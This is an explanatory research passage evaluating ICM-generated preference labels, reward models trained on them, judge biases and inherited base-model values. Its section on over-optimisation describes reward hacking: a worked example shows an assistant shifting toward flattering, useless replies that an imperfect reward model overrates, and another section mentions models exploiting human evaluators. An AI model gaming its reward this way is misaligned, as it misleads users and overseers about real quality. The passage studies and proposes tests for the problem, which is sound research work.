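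As a partial check, Mahbub and colleagues asked the model about the two opposing answers to a survey question separately and counted how often it labelled exactly one true. The model passed more often when prompted with ICM's labels than with gold labels or no examples. This is not surprising, because ICM enforces the same kind of consistency when it chooses its labels. A model can also pass by consistently choosing the wrong answer. A stronger test would reword the questions, shuffle the options and repeat the whole search. If accuracy moved by several points, the half-point difference between ICM and gold labels on GlobalOpinionQA would mean little.

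The test on held-out questions shows that the labels help with other questions from the same survey. A researcher could check whether a match with a group's opinions on some issues extends to others by using ICM to label only questions about the economy, then testing the model on questions about religion or family life.

Finally, the researcher could swap labels between countries, as with Ann and Ben, and score only the questions where the countries' most common answers differ. If the labels for Nigeria match Nigerian answers no better than British answers on those questions, ICM has found the answers the model predicts for people in general.

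## How reward models trained on the labels behave

Surveys and personal ratings evaluate the labels directly. But people usually label pairs of replies to train a reward model, which is then used to train an assistant. A researcher can therefore train on all the labels without deciding whether each one is right, then test how good the resulting assistant is. Wen and colleagues did this with data that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had collected to train its own products.

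This approach needs no gold labels, but it evaluates the assistant, which is several steps removed from the labels. Each step can hide an existing error or introduce a new one.

| Step | How an error can stay hidden | How an error can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Labels train a reward model | Scattered mistakes average out | Mistakes that follow a pattern become a rule, and the base model's own leanings come through |
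| The reward model trains an assistant | Short training may never produce the replies that the reward model misjudges | Long training favours the replies that the reward model overrates |
| A judge scores the assistant | A judge with the same mistaken standard approves | A judge with a different standard marks down good replies |

### From labels to scores

Reward models usually learn their scores through the Bradley–Terry formula. If 80% of the labels on one kind of pair favour the better reply, the best-fitting scores put that reply ahead by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points.

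Suppose a set of 5,000 labels is 80% accurate. If the 1,000 mistakes are random, most labels still favor the better reply on every kind of pair, and a reward model with enough data could rank every pair correctly. If all 1,000 mistakes are on pairs where the worse reply sounds more confident, the reward model learns to prefer replies that are confidently wrong, and its accuracy stays at 80%.

ICM's mistakes are likely to follow a pattern, because the search favours labels that the model can predict from other labels. In the accuracy-matched control, ICM's labels still beat equally accurate labels with random errors. But Wen and colleagues ran that control by putting labelled examples in a prompt, which had room for about 160 on Alpaca. A reward model is trained on thousands of labels, which gives random errors more chance to cancel out, so ICM's advantage could shrink or even reverse.

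Production data also required a different version of ICM, because the original needs all the labelled examples to fit in one prompt, and a single production example can take up thousands of tokens (the word fragments a model reads). The scalable variant starts with the model's own labels for every item and splits the dataset into parts. With five parts of 1,000 pairs, for example, it fine-tunes a model on four parts and uses that model to relabel the fifth. It does this for every part, then repeats the cycle. When labels contradict each other, it keeps the one the model is most confident about and changes the others to fit.

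This variant never calculates U(D) and never rejects a change, so evidence about the original search only partly applies to it. It also starts with a complete set of the model's own labels, and the original search often got stuck when it started that way.

### The production experiment

In the January 2026 version of their paper, Wen and colleagues used ICM with Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 preference pairs. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on production-grade human labels. They then trained one assistant against each reward model for 250,000 episodes. In each episode, the assistant answered a prompt and received a score. Both assistants then answered prompts from *RewardBench* (2024), a public benchmark for reward models, and a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the answers.

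The two assistants performed equally well on average, but the one trained with ICM's labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. It also learned about 2.5 times as fast on chat.

Whether two assistants with different strengths tie on average depends on the mix of prompts. If the ICM assistant were four points ahead on chat and safety and four behind on maths and code, it would tie on an even mix but lead by 2.4 points for someone whose prompts were 80% chat and safety. Someone who mostly wants help with poems might therefore prefer it. But it did better on chat, where answers are hard to check, and worse on maths and code, where checking is easier. This pattern would be expected if ICM's labels captured style and judgement well, but also if the judge were lenient wherever nobody can catch its mistakes.

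The June 2025 version of the paper reported a win for the assistant trained without human labels, but that result came from a quite different experiment.

| | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Reward models from Claude 3 Haiku, assistants from Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Preference pairs | Nearly 400,000, of which ICM labelled 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Training episodes | 20,000 | 250,000 |
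| Judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reward model, in head-to-head comparisons | Claude 4 Opus's reward model, scoring answers to RewardBench prompts |
| Result for the ICM assistant | Won 60% of comparisons | Level on average |

In the earlier experiment, a reward model trained on ICM's 6,000 labels supplied the other labels, about 98% of the total, so any mistaken rule it had learned could affect almost the entire dataset. Both assistants were also weak. The public version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training, won 92% of its comparisons with the assistant trained on human labels.

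Too much changed between the versions to say why the win became a tie. The later result is probably the better guide, because the assistants trained for longer and the model was stronger. Wen and colleagues' shorter account on Anthropic's website still reported the earlier win in June 2026.

### The reward models' own results

RewardBench pairs each prompt with two answers and measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the one the benchmark's makers chose as better. In the June 2025 experiment, the reward model trained without human labels scored 75.0%, and the one trained with them scored 72.2%. For the January 2026 version, Wen and colleagues varied the model and the amount of data.

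| Reward model trained on ICM's labels | 512 pairs | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63% | 69% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74% | 79% |

Reward models trained on 5,000 pairs labeled by ICM beat those trained on 512 human labels by 15.2% with Haiku and by 6% with Sonnet. For Sonnet, the human labels gave a score of about 73% if the 6% is in percentage points, or nearly 75% if it is a relative increase. ICM scored 74% with 512 pairs, so its lead with Sonnet came almost entirely from having ten times as many pairs. The comparison is fair for a developer who can't afford more human labels, since ICM can label more pairs without them, but it doesn't show that an ICM label is more useful than a human one.

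Compared with 5,000 human labels, ICM was slightly ahead with Haiku but behind on average with Sonnet. On two hard parts of the test, Chat-Hard and Math-debiased, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues explain that a label-free method can't exceed the abilities a model already has. They still expect such methods to overtake human labels once models are far better than people at the tasks. In this comparison, though, the stronger model gained more from human labels than the weaker one did.

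### Who chose the better answers

A reward model's score on RewardBench measures how often it prefers the same answer as the benchmark's makers. *RewardBench* takes its chat pairs from two popular tests of chatbots. In the safety pairs built from harmful requests, the preferred answer is a refusal. The maths pairs each pair a reference solution with an incorrect one written by a model, so a reward model might score well by recognising the style of reference solutions without checking the mathematics.

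Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts, mostly written by real users. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on them. They avoided using human preferences as the standard because these are subjective. They labelled an answer as factually accurate or inaccurate only if two language models agreed, and used programs to check whether answers followed precise instructions. They also kept the safety items conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. These choices suit a test of accuracy, but they remove most of the questions on which tastes differ.

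One part of the benchmark does suit such questions. It has 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that have several equally good answers. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the gaps among right answers. If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "chair" 1.0, the reward model passes, because "green" is 1.6 above "chair" and only 0.4 below "red". If "green" scores 1.2 instead, the order is still correct, but training would push an assistant towards "red" much more strongly than away from "chair". ICM's True/False labels could encourage this fault, because they mark one answer as better in every pair.

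### A judge that is also a reward model

The Claude 4 Opus reward model only estimates which answers people would prefer, but its scores are still some independent evidence because neither assistant was trained against it. If an assistant had learned to exploit a quirk in its own reward model, that would not raise its score from the Claude 4 Opus model unless both reward models had the same quirk.

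The judge might share the bias in the labels. If Claude models in general overrated poems that rhyme, while readers didn't care about rhyme, ICM would label rhyming poems as better and the reward model would learn to reward rhyme. The assistant would then write in rhyme, and the judge would rate its poems highly. Every score in the experiment would look good, even though readers would be no happier with the poems.

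The judge could also be biased in the opposite direction. It probably learned from human preference data like the data used to train the rival reward model, so it may favour the assistant trained on human labels. That would make the tie more impressive. We can't tell from the scores alone which bias is larger.

Even a fairly accurate judge can turn a tie into a clear win if its mistakes favour one side. Suppose people would prefer each assistant in 50 of 100 comparisons, and the judge disagrees with them in 25. If 17 of its mistakes favour the ICM assistant and 8 favour the rival, the ICM assistant wins 50 + 17 − 8 = 59 comparisons. That is close to the 60% in the June 2025 version, though there is no evidence that the 60% arose this way. A researcher could check by having people compare a sample of the same answers and counting how many of the judge's mistakes favour each assistant. Human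 ratings were used in a similar way to check the judge model in OvertonBench.

### Whether an accurate reward model trains a better assistant

With Claude 4 Sonnet, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average, but the two assistants performed equally well. Other research suggests that this is not unusual.

Malik and colleagues tested two uses of reward models, one of which was best-of-N sampling, where a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers, accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. Most of the tasks, such as maths and programming, had answers that a researcher can check.

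Benchmark accuracy predicted the assistant's results much less well when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Before this training, the assistant averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about 60. But results dropped sharply when the reward model and the assistant came from different starting models, even if the reward model scored well on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results. The June 2025 experiment with ICM had a mismatch of this kind between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Wen and colleagues call an oversight.

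*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers the explanation that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the speed of training also depends on how far apart they are. If a reward model gives three equally likely replies 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the assistant gets a clear training signal. If it gives them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the order is the same but the signal is weak. The paper calls the spread of scores over the assistant's likely replies the reward variance, V, and proves that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to V^(−1/3). In the example, the second set of scores has a variance 1,600 times smaller, which makes this minimum time about twelve times longer.

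The experiment used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgement, so "accuracy" here means agreement with ArmoRM. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the assistant's own replies and replies from other models, and a sixth was built to rank everything correctly but with small gaps between its scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the assistant's replies | Accuracy on other models' replies |
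|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the assistant's replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other models' replies | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model with a perfect ranking improved the assistant more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, real improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' replies. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them artificial, so the exact values mean little. Razin and colleagues also point out that accuracy is not harmful in itself and matters more as training goes on.

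RewardBench measures a reward model's accuracy on answers from other models, and that kind of accuracy was the worst predictor here. For ICM, the reward model's accuracy on pairs of replies from the assistant it will train would be more useful.

The evidence is weaker still for individual tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models follow the preferences of particular users. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N sampling and 0.37 with that after reinforcement learning. Two older datasets adapted for the same purpose did worse, at 0.14 or less. The reported values are consistent with a comparison of just six reward models. If so, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance. A high score on a personalised benchmark is therefore not yet good evidence that an assistant will suit its user.

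### What faster learning shows

The ICM assistant's quick progress on chat does not show that the labels are good, since a reward can be easy to learn because it is easy to exploit. For example, of the four public reward models Razin and colleagues compared, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every assistant they trained, and the scores it gave rose the most during training. But it was inaccurate, with 65.4 on RewardBench compared with 90.9 for the best of the four, and real quality did not rise to match its scores.

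Coherent labels may help an assistant learn this quickly whether or not they are right. If 90% of the labels on some kind of pair favour the same sort of reply, the best-fitting gap in reward scores is ln 9, or 2.2. If 99% do, the gap is ln 99, or 4.6, and the variance of the scores is more than four times as large. Annotators disagree with each other, which shrinks the gaps for human labels. ICM removes much of this inconsistency by design. But labels that always favoured the longer reply would be just as consistent, and an assistant trained with the resulting reward model would quickly learn to write long replies.

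Faster growth in the judge's score is better evidence than faster growth in the training reward, which would show only that the reward was easy to raise. The assistant wasn't trained to raise the judge's score, though both scores would rise if the reward model and the judge shared a preference for length or rhyme. A researcher could put the two reward models on the same scale, as Razin and colleagues did, and compare the assistants when both have moved equally far from the starting model. If human readers still prefer the ICM assistant, its advantage comes from the labels themselves.

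### When training goes too far

Razin and colleagues also found that, after long enough training against an imperfect reward model, the real quality of the assistant's replies stopped improving and sometimes fell. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking, and it happens because the assistant increasingly produces replies that the reward model overrates.

The arithmetic of reinforcement learning shows why a reward model can look excellent beforehand. Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single prompt, the ideal solution gives each reply y the probability

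p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(β · r(y))

where p₀ is the starting probability, r is the reward model's score, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Now imagine an assistant with three possible replies. It gives an ordinary reply 90% of the time, a good one 9.9% of the time, and a flattering but useless one 0.1% of the time. Their real values are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

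| Strength of optimisation, β | Ordinary | Good | Flattering | Average reward | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 60.4% | 12.3% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 58.2% | 32.1% | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.4% | 19.6% | 79.9% | 1.79 | −0.60 |

The reward model correctly ranks 98.9% of pairs of different replies from the untrained assistant, because that assistant hardly ever gives the flattering reply. The reward rises throughout training, while the real value rises and then falls below where it began.

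The assistant had far more chance to find such replies in the later ICM experiment, which ran for 250,000 episodes, than in the earlier one, which ran for 20,000. It still stayed level with its rival according to a judge that it had not trained against. This is some evidence against severe over-optimisation, at least of flaws that the judge doesn't share. But the number of episodes alone doesn't show how far training moved the assistant, because a strong penalty can keep it close to its starting point however long it trains.

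### Values that come from the base model

A reward model begins as a language model, so it has biases before it is trained on any labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured these biases by having ten leading reward models, built on Llama or Google's Gemma, score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used 54 versions of the prompt, half of them about the worst thing.

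Reward models built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The underlying language models showed the same difference, including the versions that had not been trained as assistants.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models on identical data. The difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. Reducing the difference took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models built on Qwen, another model family, still differed from both after that many pairs. These results come mostly from one-word answers and models with two or three billion parameters. Earlier work found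 similar patterns in longer answers, and the difference between the underlying language models grew with their size.

The ICM experiment used 5,000 pairs. If Claude behaves at all like these models, both of its reward models probably kept most of the leanings of Claude 4 Sonnet, whichever labels they learned from. That may partly explain why the two assistants performed equally well. Training another reward model on Claude's zero-shot labels for the same pairs would show how much the search contributed.

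Enough human labels can pull a reward model away from its base model's leanings, but ICM's labels come from the base model itself, so adding more of them may only confirm those leanings. Checking the labels for mistakes would not reveal this, because a leaning such as valuing freedom above love is not a mistake.

A researcher can look for inherited values by running ICM on the same pairs with two unrelated base models, such as Llama and Gemma. The pairs the models label differently show what each one contributed, though finding no differences would not rule out a leaning that both share.

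### Tests for matters of taste

Wen and colleagues accept that people still have to check whether a model interprets its instructions as intended. For tasks without correct answers, the most direct check is to let the people concerned choose. Readers of poetry, for example, could give both assistants their own requests and pick the poem they prefer without knowing which assistant wrote it. If 400 readers each make one choice, the margin of error is about five percentage points, which is small enough to detect a real preference of 60% but not one of 52%.

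The researcher should keep the poems to similar lengths, because length affected people's choices in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. Readers also need a "no preference" option, because without one a tie could mean either indifference or sharp disagreement. Immediate choices can also mislead. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models learned to exploit human evaluators, so it would help to ask some readers again a week later, after they reread the poems.

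A researcher can test the reward model with less work by planting flaws in replies. Even where tastes differ, some changes make a reply worse for nearly everyone. The researcher could take 200 poems written on request and, in each one, repeat a stanza as if by accident, drop the ending, or change the name of the person whose birthday the poem celebrates. The reward model should score the original higher almost every time. The test also needs harmless edits for comparison, such as replacing a word with an equally good one. If the original beats the flawed version in 95% of pairs but also beats the harmlessly edited version in 90%, the reward model is mostly detecting edits.

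Some of the flaws should be ones the base model is likely to favor, such as flattery or confident nonsense, because ICM's labels would pass these mistakes on to the reward model. The size of each penalty also matters, because a reward model that takes off 0.1 for a missing ending and 2 for not rhyming will train the assistant to rhyme even when that means leaving out the ending.

A test for over-optimisation should apply increasing optimisation pressure. A researcher can have an assistant write 4 replies to each prompt, select the one that reward model A scores highest, and score it with reward model B. Repeating this with 16 and then 100 replies increases the pressure without further training.

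Some divergence between A's and B's scores is normal. If the scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.7, the reply A rates highest out of 16 is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on A's scores and 1.2 on B's. With 100 replies, the figures are 2.5 and 1.8. The gap grows from about 0.5 to 0.75 although nothing has gone wrong. It is a warning sign if B's score levels off or falls while A's keeps rising.

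If both reward models were trained on the same ICM labels, they can share a mistake, and both scores can rise while quality falls. B should therefore have a different base model and, if possible, be trained on a few hundred choices made by the assistant's intended users. A fall in B's score may still mean only that A and B reflect different preferences. To check, the researcher can show readers the replies selected just before and just after the two scores diverge. If the readers prefer the earlier replies, the optimisation has gone too far for them.
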